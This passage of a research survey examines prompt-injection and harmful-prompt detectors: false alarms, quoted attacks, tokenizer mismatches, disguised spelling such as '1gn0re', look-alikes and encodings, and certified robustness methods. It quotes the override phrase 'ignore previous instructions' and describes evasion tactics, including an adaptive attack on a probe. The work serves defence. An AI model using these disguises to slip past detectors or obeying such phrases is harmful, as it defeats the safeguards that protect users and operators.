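| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 13.3 | 79.1 |
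| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 77.4 |

When developing their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu first added 435 attacks in 17 formats, such as emails, tables and log files, to the training data. The share of attacks caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but false positives on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. One possible reason is that the added examples were all attacks, so the detector may have learned to treat the formats themselves as signs of an attack. To teach a detector that format doesn't matter, developers would also need benign texts in the same formats.

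Li and Liu reduced the false positives by feeding the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a shortcut. They then generated 1,000 benign texts containing these tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. The last row of the table shows the results.

More recent guard models do much better on NotInject, though many still produce more false positives as the number of suspicious words increases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had no false positives. A low false positive rate alone doesn't show that a model detects attacks well, since Llama Guard 3 also flagged almost nothing in the 2024 comparison and missed most of the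 attacks.

Allowing for synonyms can bring back some of these false alarms. One of Munirathinam's detectors aligns a text with known attacks and gives partial credit for related words. This raised the F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) from 0.033 to 0.378 on a public collection of injections, but it also raised the number of false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13. In a small test, an attacker who knew the list of related words cut the detector's detections from 19 out of 20 to none.

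Quotation causes a similar problem, because a quoted attack contains exactly the same words as a real one. Philosophers distinguish using a word, as in "Bananas have a peel", from mentioning it, as in "'Bananas' has 7 letters". Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this distinction on hateful or false statements and on replies that rejected them. GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. When asked only to flag harmful text, it wrongly flagged 8.9% and 10.2% of these replies, respectively. It made this error more often on replies where it had also misclassified mention as use (15.8%) than on the others (4.5%).

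Convolution with maximum pooling has trouble distinguishing a quoted attack from a real one. For the two-word filter that gives "ignore instructions" a score of 5, surrounding text can raise the maximum but can't lower it. A security bulletin that quotes the phrase therefore scores at least 5 on this filter, as an attack containing it does. Other filters could respond to quotation marks and lower the final score, but an attacker could then add quotation marks to a real attack.

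The correct label for a quoted attack also depends on the detector's purpose. For content moderation, a reply that quotes an insult to reject it is benign. A detector that protects an AI agent, however, should treat a bulletin that quotes an attack as dangerous if the agent might follow the quoted instruction, even though the bulletin's author meant no harm.

### What the protected model can read

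Shifting every letter of an instruction three places along the alphabet turns it into gibberish for any language model that can't reverse the shift. Whether the shifted text is dangerous therefore depends on the model behind the detector. If a developer replaces that model with a more capable one, the same text can go from harmless to an attack.

The detector should treat two texts as equivalent exactly when the protected model does. Otherwise, it will miss disguised attacks that only the model can decode, or raise alarms about messages that are harmless because the model can't decode them.

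Disagreement can begin with how software splits a text into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a text x in only one way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. For example, the vocabulary might contain "ignore" as well as "ig" and "nore". *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses T(x) for the set of all token sequences that spell out x. A model f satisfies tokenization invariance if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any t₁ and t₂ in T(x).

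*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models can understand words split into tokens in unusual ways and answer fluently, even though they treat the text as full of spelling mistakes. Developers of a detector therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar sequence of tokens is meaningless to the model they are protecting.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends testing whether the detector and the production model handle invisible characters and look-alike letters in the same way. It also recommends inspecting the raw text before tokenization, because after tokenization a difference between the two systems may have removed the evidence.

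### Disguise as evidence

Even if a disguise leaves the meaning of a text unchanged, it can change the probability that the text is an attack. Suppose that 1,000 of every million messages are attacks, and that a tenth of attacks but only 1 in 10,000 benign messages are disguised. Each million messages then includes 100 disguised attacks and about 100 disguised benign messages. About half of disguised messages are attacks, compared with one in a thousand of all messages. A detector that is exactly invariant to the disguise can't use the disguise as evidence.

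The filter in *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects encoded text by its average number of characters per token. Tokenizers assign long tokens to strings that are common in their training data, so ordinary English needs fewer tokens than encoded text. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after each letter is shifted along the alphabet, which lowers the average from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter flags any text with an average below 2.92.

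Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With four different tokenizers, it separated plain from encoded text with at least 99.7% accuracy. The filter lets through attacks written in plain English. The encoded texts were versions of the same ordinary prompts, so the test doesn't show how often the filter would catch an attack or how often benign users send encoded text.

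The filter also has trouble with Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text can have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using a second tokenizer to recognise such languages, but they didn't test disguised text in them. Light misspellings are harder to detect this way than full encoding. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), detecting misspelled words with a similar measure, how finely a tokenizer splits each word, gave an F1 score of only 0.70 to 0.75.

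A system can normalise text and still treat the disguise as a warning sign. *Unvalidated Trust* advises comparing the raw text with the normalised version, recording which characters the software removed or replaced, and raising an alert when those characters are suspicious. The classifier receives the normalised text, so it remains invariant to the disguise.

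## What works best against disguised spelling: architecture, normalisation or training examples?

Disguised spelling is a promising case for a built-in invariance because developers can often write down the change that turns the text back into a known attack. Besides architecture, normalisation and training examples, they can rely on a large language model, which may have learned to read odd spellings from its training text.

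### How a changed letter hides a word

Most current detectors split text into word pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. A common method takes the longest piece that matches the start of a word, then repeats this on the rest. If the vocabulary contains "ignore", "gn", "re" and all individual characters, "ignore" is one token, while "1gn0re" is split into "1", "gn", "0" and "re".

Changing two of the six characters in "ignore" replaces the network's entire input for the word with four pieces. Nothing in the network's design relates the vectors for those pieces to the vector for "ignore", so training on attacks that contain "ignore" does not adjust them. The vector for "1" mostly reflects the dates, prices and lists in which the digit normally occurs.

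An invisible character in the middle of a word can split it in the same way. A transformer's later layers combine neighbouring tokens, so it may still recognise the word, but only if it has learned what those pieces mean together.

### Characters, bytes and look-alikes

A character-level network has one vector for each character, so "1gn0re" shares four of its six vectors with "ignore". A character-level CNN works like Kim's sentence classifier, except that its filters slide over characters instead of words. The table shows the input to a filter three characters wide.

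| Text | Windows of three characters | Windows shared with "ignore" |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | ign, gno, nor, ore | 4 |
| 1gnore | 1gn, gno, nor, ore | 3 |
| ign0re | ign, gn0, n0r, 0re | 1 |
| 1gn0re | 1gn, gn0, n0r, 0re | 0 |

Replacing one character changes at most three windows, because the filter is three characters wide. Even a changed window can keep part of its score, since "gn0" still has the contributions of "g" and "n". The network may therefore be less sensitive to respelling than a word-piece detector, but it is not invariant to it. Putting a space between all the letters leaves none of the original windows intact.

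Sharing a filter across positions doesn't make "o" and "0" equivalent, because they still have different vectors. Giving them the same vector requires a list of look-alike pairs and has the same effect as replacing one character with the other before classification.

A byte-level model processes text as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store it. The model has a vector for each of the 256 values, so no input produces an unknown token. But UTF-8, the most common text encoding, stores the Latin "o" as the byte 111 and its Cyrillic look-alike as two bytes, 208 and 190. If the training data contain only plain English, the vectors for 208 and 190 receive no training.

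A network can be exactly invariant to letter order. Belinkov and Bisk (2018), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, represented each word by the average of its character vectors. Scrambling the letters doesn't change the average, so "ingore" and "ignore" become the same input. So do "ignore" and "region", which have the same six letters. The averages helped with scrambled words but not with other typing errors, which change the letters themselves. Belinkov and Bisk had more success training a character-level CNN on several kinds of error at once.

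### Tests of small networks

In *Comparative Benchmarking of Deep Learning Architectures for Detecting Adversarial Attacks*, Kushnerov, Shevchuk and colleagues (2026) compared eight networks on the Malicious Prompt Detection Dataset, which has 39,234 prompts, half of them malicious. One network was a transformer, and two worked with characters. The comparison also included BiLSTMs, which read a text one unit at a time from both ends and keep a running summary.

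Kushnerov and colleagues found that a word-level BiLSTM was the most accurate on ordinary prompts at 96.8%, ahead of a character-level BiLSTM at 96.0% and the transformer at 91.9%. They then disguised prompts with extra spaces or look-alike letters and scored the networks' robustness, with higher scores being better. The character-level BiLSTM scored 1.0 for spaces and 0.98 for look-alikes. The transformer scored 0.61 for spaces, and a ResNet, a design borrowed from image recognition, scored only 0.02.

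The gap between 1.0 and 0.61 doesn't show what the architecture contributed, because the character-level BiLSTM and the transformer differ in both network type and units of text. None of the eight networks is a named pretrained detector such as Prompt Guard, so the transformer's result may not apply to the detectors that companies use. A BiLSTM isn't designed to ignore spaces, so its perfect score must come from what it learned or from how the researchers prepared the text, and that score may not hold for other disguises.

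The results on outside data are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, performance fell by only 2–4% on external datasets. But according to the introduction, the character-level BiLSTM was only 54.7% accurate on a set called "Malignant", about 41 points lower than on the original data. It was still about two and a half times as accurate as the word-level networks. Character-level input may therefore have helped considerably on that set, but it did not make the detector reliable.

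*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites these results as a sign that small networks may resist disguise better than transformers. Its detector averages the outputs of three BiLSTMs with about 47 million trainable parameters in total. These networks use multilingual BERT's word pieces, so a respelled word can break up as described above.

GuardNet's development provides more evidence about data than about architecture. Stronger measures against overfitting, with the same training data, raised the F1 score by 0.048. Removing sources with restrictive licences lowered it by about 0.16, and training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. Neves and colleagues conclude that variety in the training examples matters more than the network. However, none of these changes replaced the BiLSTM with another type of network, so the results don't establish how much architecture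 matters.

The final detector reached an F1 score of 0.92 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the project, though the researchers acknowledge that these prompts may repeat publicly known attacks. On 200 prompts from a separate benchmark, its AUROC was 0.747. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign text, so guessing gives 0.5. Larger language models did better on that benchmark.

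### Undoing the disguise first

The effect of normalisation is easier to isolate because it can be tested on a fixed classifier. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) did this with a Polish content-safety classifier, based on a pretrained transformer, that assigns texts to five categories, such as hate, crime and self-harm. Their normaliser maps Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters, rejoins spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated characters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, emails and numbers unchanged.

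They applied six disguises to 520 harmful prompts. The table shows macro F1, the average F1 score across the five categories, and the percentage of category decisions that each disguise changed. Macro F1 was 0.496 on the undisguised prompts.

| Disguise | Also used in training? | Macro F1, disguised | Macro F1, normalised | Decisions changed, disguised | Decisions changed, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
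| Look-alike letters | Yes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits for letters | Yes | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Accents removed | Yes | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Spaces inserted | No | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Characters repeated | No | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Several at once | No | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Average | | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

On this test, the normaliser recovered 6.9 of the roughly nine points lost to disguised spelling, without any retraining. That gain was about twice the transformer's 3.4-point lead on undisguised prompts over a simple linear classifier that counts words and short character sequences.

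Look-alike letters were the only disguise that changed no decisions. An exact invariance should produce this result, since each look-alike maps back to one letter. Digits are ambiguous, as "fa1l" could be "fail" or "fall", and shortening a run of characters can damage a word with a genuine double letter. Combined disguises are harder still, possibly because one disguise can prevent the rule for another from matching. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore removed accents, because the original letters can't always be recovered and the classifier already coped well without the accents.

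Górski and colleagues generated the test's disguises themselves, and the normaliser contained rules for most of them. They describe the experiment as a partly closed loop that doesn't show how the defence would fare against an adaptive attacker. All 520 prompts were harmful, so it also doesn't show whether the normaliser would cause false alarms on harmless text.

The table also provides some indirect evidence about training examples. Without the normaliser, the three disguises in the training data lowered macro F1 by an average of 0.037, while the other three lowered it by 0.147. Some disguises do more damage than others, so training may explain only part of this difference. Replacing letters with digits lowered macro F1 by 0.081 even though that disguise was in the training data.

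### Training on disguised examples

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) relied on training examples and used no normaliser. Their detector is a 600-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on 464,092 Russian and English texts. About 39,000 of these were copies they had disguised in eight ways. They disguised both harmful and benign texts so that the model would not learn to treat a disguise as proof of an attack.

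The test applied eight disguises to 345 harmful and 450 benign Russian requests. Five of the disguises were also in the training data. The results are percentages.

| Disguise | In training? | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6 | 19.3 |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Symbols replacing letters | Yes | 12.2 | 12.7 |
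| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5 | 26.2 |
| All lower case | No | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| All capitals | No | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7 | 10.7 |

An exactly invariant detector would have the same two figures in every row. This one missed two to three times as many harmful requests when they were in disguises it had trained on as when they were undisguised. Much of a disguise's effect evidently remained even after the detector had trained on thousands of examples of it.

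The table also happens to show how normalisation would perform. Lower-casing a text gives the same result whether it started with random capitals, all capitals or ordinary ones, so a version of the detector that lower-cased its input would have the "all lower case" figures for all of these texts. With random capitals, it would miss 4.6% of harmful requests instead of 13.6%, and flag 3.3% of benign ones instead of 19.3%. For this disguise, that one-line change to the code would work better than the 6,163 training examples did. On ordinary text, the lower-casing detector would miss slightly more harmful requests (4.6% instead of 4.1%) but raise fewer false alarms.

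It is harder to tell how well the training carried over to new disguises. Two of the three new ones change only capitalisation, and the model had already been trained on random capitalisation. The third, informal rewriting, is probably closer to paraphrase than to respelling, so the 30.7% may reflect the difficulty of new wording rather than new spelling.

Oblakov and colleagues also had trouble reducing one kind of error without increasing the other. In a later round of training, they reduced false alarms on texts in the wrong keyboard layout from 26.2% to 22.2%, but the share of disguised harmful requests that the model missed rose from 9.7% to 11.6%. None of their mixtures of training data avoided this trade-off. They used the same model size throughout, so a larger model might have done better.

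### Do larger models need special training?

The same tests included Qwen3Guard, a family of detectors in three sizes, which Oblakov and colleagues did not help train. The table shows percentages for the Russian requests, averaged over all eight disguises.

| Detector | Trainable numbers | Missed, plain | Missed, disguised | Benign flagged, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14 | 21 | 12 |
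| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5 | 13 | 13 |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest requests with and without disguises. But the disguises raised the share of missed requests by seven to nine percentage points for all four detectors, so HiveTraceGuard-Pro's special training didn't noticeably reduce the effect. The largest Qwen3Guard had a higher F1 score on the disguised requests, 0.89 compared with 0.85, because it raised far fewer false alarms, but it took about ten times as long per request.

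General-purpose models may already have some of this ability. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, the role of a customer-service assistant and tried to make it abandon that role. When it complied with an attack, they reran the attack and replaced the internal values at one layer with the average from runs in which it had refused. Before layer 19 this rarely changed the outcome, but at layer 24 it made the model refuse in about 90% of cases.

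Wen and colleagues then trained a probe at each of three layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as input. The disguised attacks in the test had digits in place of letters. They also tested the probes on 100 benign queries with vocabulary typical of injections.

| Layer | AUROC | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.888 | 13.3% |
| 24 | 0.993 | 100% |
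| 36 | 0.892 | 100% |

At layer 1, the internal values still depend mainly on the individual tokens, so the values for "1nj3ct" are unlike those for "inject". By layer 24, the model has combined the tokens and, according to the researchers, represents whether it is about to comply. The probe at that layer also caught every attack that used invisible characters, synonyms, random noise or Base64 encoding.

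A probe on the protected model uses that model's own tokens and layers, so it also avoids the mismatches that can arise with a separate detector. If the probe misses a disguise because the model can't decode it, the attack is unlikely to work anyway.

The evidence for this probe is limited. The attacks were mostly artificial, in English and only one message long. The benign queries contained suspicious vocabulary but not disguised spelling, so a probe that flagged every oddly spelled text could have caught all the disguised attacks without flagging those queries. An adaptive attack with access to the probe's score reduced the probe's detection rate from 100% to 48%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend the probe as an additional signal, not as a defence by itself.

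### Disguised prompts among clean ones

Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, argue that a detector can score almost perfectly while its internal representation of disguised text remains fragile. They trained three small transformers to sort prompts into four classes: clean prompts, prompts with an instruction added at the start, prompts with one added at the end, and disguised prompts. They generated 10,000 examples of each class from sentence templates. All three models reached an F1 score of about 0.99.

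Mashaido and Das then measured the distances between prompts in the last layer of DistilBERT, one of the three models. A clean and a disguised prompt were 24.34 apart on average, but the closest such pair was 1.02 apart. Two clean prompts were 1.71 apart on average, so at least one disguised prompt lay well inside the clean group. They call this "latent embedding collapse" and take it as a sign that an attacker could exploit the overlap.

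The distance between the closest pair is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a single unusual prompt out of 10,000 can determine it. The other distances suggest that few prompts overlap. If 4% of the disguised prompts lay among the clean ones and the rest were about 25 away, the average distance would be about 24.3 with a standard deviation of 4.6, close to the reported 24.34 and 4.51. Disguised prompts are a quarter of the data, so that 4% would be 1% of all prompts. DistilBERT misclassified 0.7% of all prompts, so the overlap may consist largely of its errors. Mashaido and Das write that the overlap also occurs when predictions are correct, but they don't report separate distances for correct and incorrect predictions.

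The experiment also can't show how the detectors would handle a new kind of disguise, because the training data contained the same kinds as the test. It does show that a detector can have a high F1 score and still place a few prompts badly, which matters because an attacker needs to find only a few of them.

### A disguise that nobody listed

Learned behaviour can depend closely on the exact form of the training examples, as tests with the wrong keyboard layout show. Typing the Russian word for "hello" with the keyboard set to English produces "ghbdtn". A few Russian letters share a key with an English punctuation mark. The training examples for an early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro had punctuation marks in place of those letters, but the test examples left five of them in Russian. The model missed 67.5% of the harmful requests disguised this way. After Oblakov and colleagues made the training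 and test disguises match and adjusted the mix of examples, it missed 12.5%. Other changes between the model versions may explain part of the improvement.

A rule that reverses the keyboard table would have restored the words in both versions, because letters that are already Russian need no change. But it would also turn some real commas and full stops into letters. The software would first have to recognise that the text was in the wrong layout, because the rule would turn ordinary English into gibberish.

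False alarms also depend on how closely a text resembles the training data. *PIDS-Bench* reports that adding attack-like benign texts to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar texts. But the false-positive rate on security-related texts from public sources stayed far above the 10% target, even when more examples were added.

| Route | What it guarantees for a listed disguise | What it offers for an unlisted one |
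|---|---|---|
| Character- or byte-level network | Nothing exact | Part of the original input may survive |
| Normalisation | The same output, if the rule fully restores the text | Nothing until someone adds a rule |
| Training examples | Nothing exact | Some benefit if it resembles a disguise in the training data |
| Probe on the protected model | Nothing exact | Possible detection if the model can read the disguise |

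Normalisation is the best-supported method for disguises that someone can describe and reverse, and the only one with an exact guarantee. Large models are the most promising option for other disguises, but the evidence is limited, and the adaptive attack on the probe shows that their ability to read disguised text is not a reliable defence.

Normalisation can cover some unlisted disguises if developers list the characters they allow instead of the ones they want to remove. If the software deletes everything except Latin letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation, the detector's output is invariant to inserting any other character, including one that no attacker has used before. Deletion doesn't restore a letter that an attacker has replaced, and this rule would delete every letter of a message in Russian. A detector for both Russian and English has to allow both alphabets, so it still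 needs a separate rule for letters that look alike.

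## Can a text classifier be made provably insensitive to small edits?

No useful classifier can be exactly invariant to every single-character edit. A series of such edits can turn any text into any other, so the classifier would have to give every text the same label. A classifier can still be built so that no single edit changes its score by more than a fixed amount.

### From a score gap to a number of edits

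Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The distance from "ignore" is one to "i gnore", two to "1gn0re" and seven to "disregard".

Let g(x) be the score of the label that the classifier chooses for text x, minus the score of a rival label. A number G is a Lipschitz constant for g if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × edit distance between x and x′

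for every pair of texts. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes Lipschitz continuity as a measure of a network's worst-case sensitivity to small input changes.

The label can't change while g is positive, so dividing g(x) by G and rounding down gives a number of edits that can't change it. For example, if the gap is 3 and G is 1.2, the result is two edits, after which the gap is still at least 0.6. Researchers call this guarantee a certificate and the number of edits its radius. The radius is similar to the image margins discussed earlier, but is measured in whole edits.

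### Bounding a convolutional network layer by layer

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives such a constant for character-level CNNs. Its method, LipsLev, calculates the most that each layer can enlarge a change and multiplies these factors together. The network sums each filter's outputs over all positions instead of taking the maximum. The table uses invented numbers for a filter three characters wide.

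| Layer | Largest possible enlargement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character vectors | The length of the longest vector, or the largest distance between two vectors if that is greater | 1.5 |
| Convolution | The sizes of the weights in the filter's slots, added together | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Sum over positions | 1 | 1 |
| Final layer | The size of the difference between the two labels' weights | 0.8 |
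| **Whole network** | **The product** | **1.2** |

The convolution adds its slots together because a replaced character appears once in each slot as the filter slides past. The fixed non-linear function that follows sets negative values to zero, which can't enlarge a change.

An insertion shifts every later character by one place. Once the shared filter has passed the insertion, its outputs are the same as before but one place later, and the sum ignores their positions. To compare lists of different lengths, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use ERP distance, a version of edit distance for vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its magnitude to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

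Ordinary training produces large Lipschitz constants. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps the constant of the whole network at or below 1. The certified number of edits is then at least the score gap, rounded down. Because the constants are computed from the weights, certifying a text takes only one run of the network.

The published proof works for replacements but has a gap for insertions and deletions. Under ERP distance, inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance, so the lists [1, 1] and [1, 0, 1] are a distance of 0 apart. A filter with weights (1, 1) and padding at the edges turns them into [1, 2, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 1], which are more than 0 apart because the inserted zero separates two neighbours that the filter had combined.

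With wide filters, this can break the bound for the whole network. Suppose a text alternates between two characters with values 0.5 and −0.5, and a filter 12 characters wide has weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Repeating one character in the middle can change the total by 15, although the formula allows only 12. For a network with one convolutional layer and filters q characters wide, multiplying the constant by (q + 1)/2 restores the guarantee, which is a factor of 5.5 for filters ten characters wide.

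### What the certificates cost

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LipsLev on AG-News, a set of news texts sorted by topic, using one convolutional layer with filters ten characters wide. Verified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and certifies for a given number of edits.

| Measure on AG-News | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original texts | 74.80% | | |
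| Accuracy under an attack called Charmer | | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Accuracy after trying every possible edit | | 62.07% | too slow |
| Verified accuracy, LipsLev | | 38.80% | 13.93% |

The exhaustive search shows that 62.07% of the texts withstand any single edit, so LipsLev's 38.80% is a valid but low estimate. No exhaustive search exists for two edits, and because of the gap in the proof, the 13.93% figure is proven only for replacements.

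LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, much less than the alternatives. An AG-News text can have up to 85,686 neighbours one edit away, and trying them all took 29 seconds per text on average. Interval bound propagation, an earlier method that tracks the range of values each part of the network can take, took 32 seconds and verified only 29.10% of texts at one edit.

LipsLev is much less accurate on unedited text than ordinary training. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, the same kind of network reached 87.2% accuracy with ordinary training but had no certificates. With LipsLev it reached 66.6%, with 7.2% verified at one edit. Adding a penalty for large constants to ordinary training was no better. The strongest penalty in one setting gave 56.2% accuracy with 55.7% verified, but a classifier that always chose the more common label would match that verified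 score, because edits can't change its output.

Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them. On a set of fake and genuine news articles, one version of the network was 95.9% accurate, with 88.9% verified at one edit and 4.3% at ten.

Extra layers lowered ordinary and verified accuracy. The method also doesn't cover transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Their tokenizers are another obstacle, since a one-character edit can replace several tokens.

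### Voting over randomly shortened copies

Randomized smoothing can provide certificates for any classifier, including a transformer. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version for edit distance, which makes many copies of a text, deletes random parts of each, classifies the copies and takes a vote.

Suppose the software deletes each word with probability p, and a share m of a text's copies receive the label "attack". An attacker then replaces or adds r words. All r changed words disappear from a share pʳ of the new copies, which therefore look like copies of the original. Even if every other copy votes "benign", the share of votes for "attack" is at least

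m − 1 + pʳ.

If p is 0.9 and m is 0.98, this is 51% after six changed words and 46% after seven. With two labels, the certificate therefore covers up to six changed words. Deleting more words can raise that limit but leaves the classifier less text to work with.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more than two labels and applied it to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, after further training on shortened texts. Its certificates count edits to whole words, so replacing "ignore" with "disregard" is one edit instead of seven character edits. The table gives accuracy on unedited texts and the median number of certified word edits.

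| Texts | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

Film reviews lose the most accuracy, possibly because a single word such as "not" can decide the label. The software estimates the vote from a sample, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Screening one text takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, on 1,000 copies for the label and another 4,000 for the certificate.

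Smoothing also helped against attacks that could make more edits than the certificate covers. Under attack by TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the spam data fell to 36.2%, while the smoothed classifier's was 95.5%. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if it ran for more than ten minutes, which may overstate the smoothed classifier's robustness because it runs more slowly.

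*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later version, makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. If the software keeps about 23 words, for example, it deletes 90% of a 230-word text and 99% of a 2,300-word one. The average certified radius grew by over 50%, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points compared with earlier smoothing methods. The number of texts that a typical certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about five additional words, because each one multiplies the number by a million or more.

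The two kinds of certificate are hard to compare fairly. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied *RS-Del* to their own AG-News network, accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and only 4.60% of texts had a certificate for one edit. But the method deleted 90% of each text's characters, and that network had not been trained to classify shortened text. With a suitably trained transformer, smoothing gives much higher accuracy and larger certificates than LipsLev, but requires far more computation per text.

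### Erasing what the attacker added

A detector can also search for the original attack inside the altered text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* for jailbreaks that add a string of tokens to a harmful request. Their procedure, erase-and-check, erases up to d tokens in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on each result and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version.

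If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the procedure catches the altered prompt whenever the filter catches the original. The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens, as shown below for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Where the added tokens can be | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
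| In one block anywhere | 20 | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |

The certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on the original harmful requests, which was 92% for a prompted Llama 2 and 100% for a trained DistilBERT. DistilBERT's training and test requests came from the same collection, so the 100% is weak evidence of how well it would detect other harmful requests. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%.

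Each extra version of a prompt that the classifier checks adds to the risk of a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues reduced this risk for DistilBERT by including shortened safe prompts in its training data. The guarantee covers only added tokens, so it doesn't hold if an attacker respells a word of the original request.

### Why injections are different

An attacker who can edit a web page may add whole paragraphs. To certify a text against 100 added words, smoothing would have to delete more than 99.3% of the words, even if every copy of the original received the same label. A 300-word message would shrink to about two words. LipsLev's certificates cover even smaller changes, measured in character edits. Changing "ignore" to "1gn0re" takes two edits, and putting spaces between its letters takes five.

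A more basic problem is that an injection can itself be a small edit. If a detector labels a recipe page benign and certifies that label for up to six word edits, it must also label the page benign after someone inserts "ignore previous instructions", so it is guaranteed to miss the attack. When each word has a 90% chance of being deleted, all three injected words are missing from 73% of the copies, so a majority vote has little chance of catching them. *AdaptDel* makes this worse by using higher deletion rates for long texts.

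This is an example of the conflict between robustness and correct labels that Tramèr and colleagues described for images. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues acknowledge both that attackers may make many edits and that a few edits can change a text's meaning.

One remedy is to certify only the label "attack", as erase-and-check does. It gives no guarantee for texts it labels safe. *RS-Del* also has an adjustable vote threshold, so a developer could flag a document when only a small share of its copies look hostile, at the risk of more false alarms.

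A certificate helps only with attacks that the detector already recognises. If the detector misses a new kind of attack by a wide margin, the same guarantee means it will also miss slightly edited versions of that attack.

Small-edit guarantees are more useful when the whole text is hostile, as in spam or a directly harmful request, because changing a few words leaves most of the evidence in place. The spam results show that smoothing can work with little loss of accuracy. The guarantees could also supplement normalisation, because a character-level certificate covers any one or two replacements, including ones nobody has listed. Erase-and-check suits a product where users can alter a known kind of request only by adding a short string at the end.

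## Can position-independent designs find an injection anywhere in a long document?

A three-word injection barely changes a 300-page report, but it should reverse the detector's classification. A detector for long documents therefore needs a score that doesn't drop as more harmless text is added around the attack. Whether a convolutional network with pooling can produce such a score depends largely on how it pools the convolution outputs.

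### What the mean loses and the maximum lets in

Suppose a detector divides a document into 200 windows and gives each a score between 0 and 1. One window contains an injection and scores 0.95, while the other 199 score 0.01. The mean is

(0.95 + 199 × 0.01)/200 = 0.0147,

which is hardly higher than the 0.01 of a document without an injection. The maximum is still 0.95.

However, with the maximum, one mistake anywhere in a benign document causes a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags each benign window with probability p, independently of the others, it flags a benign document of N windows with probability

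1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

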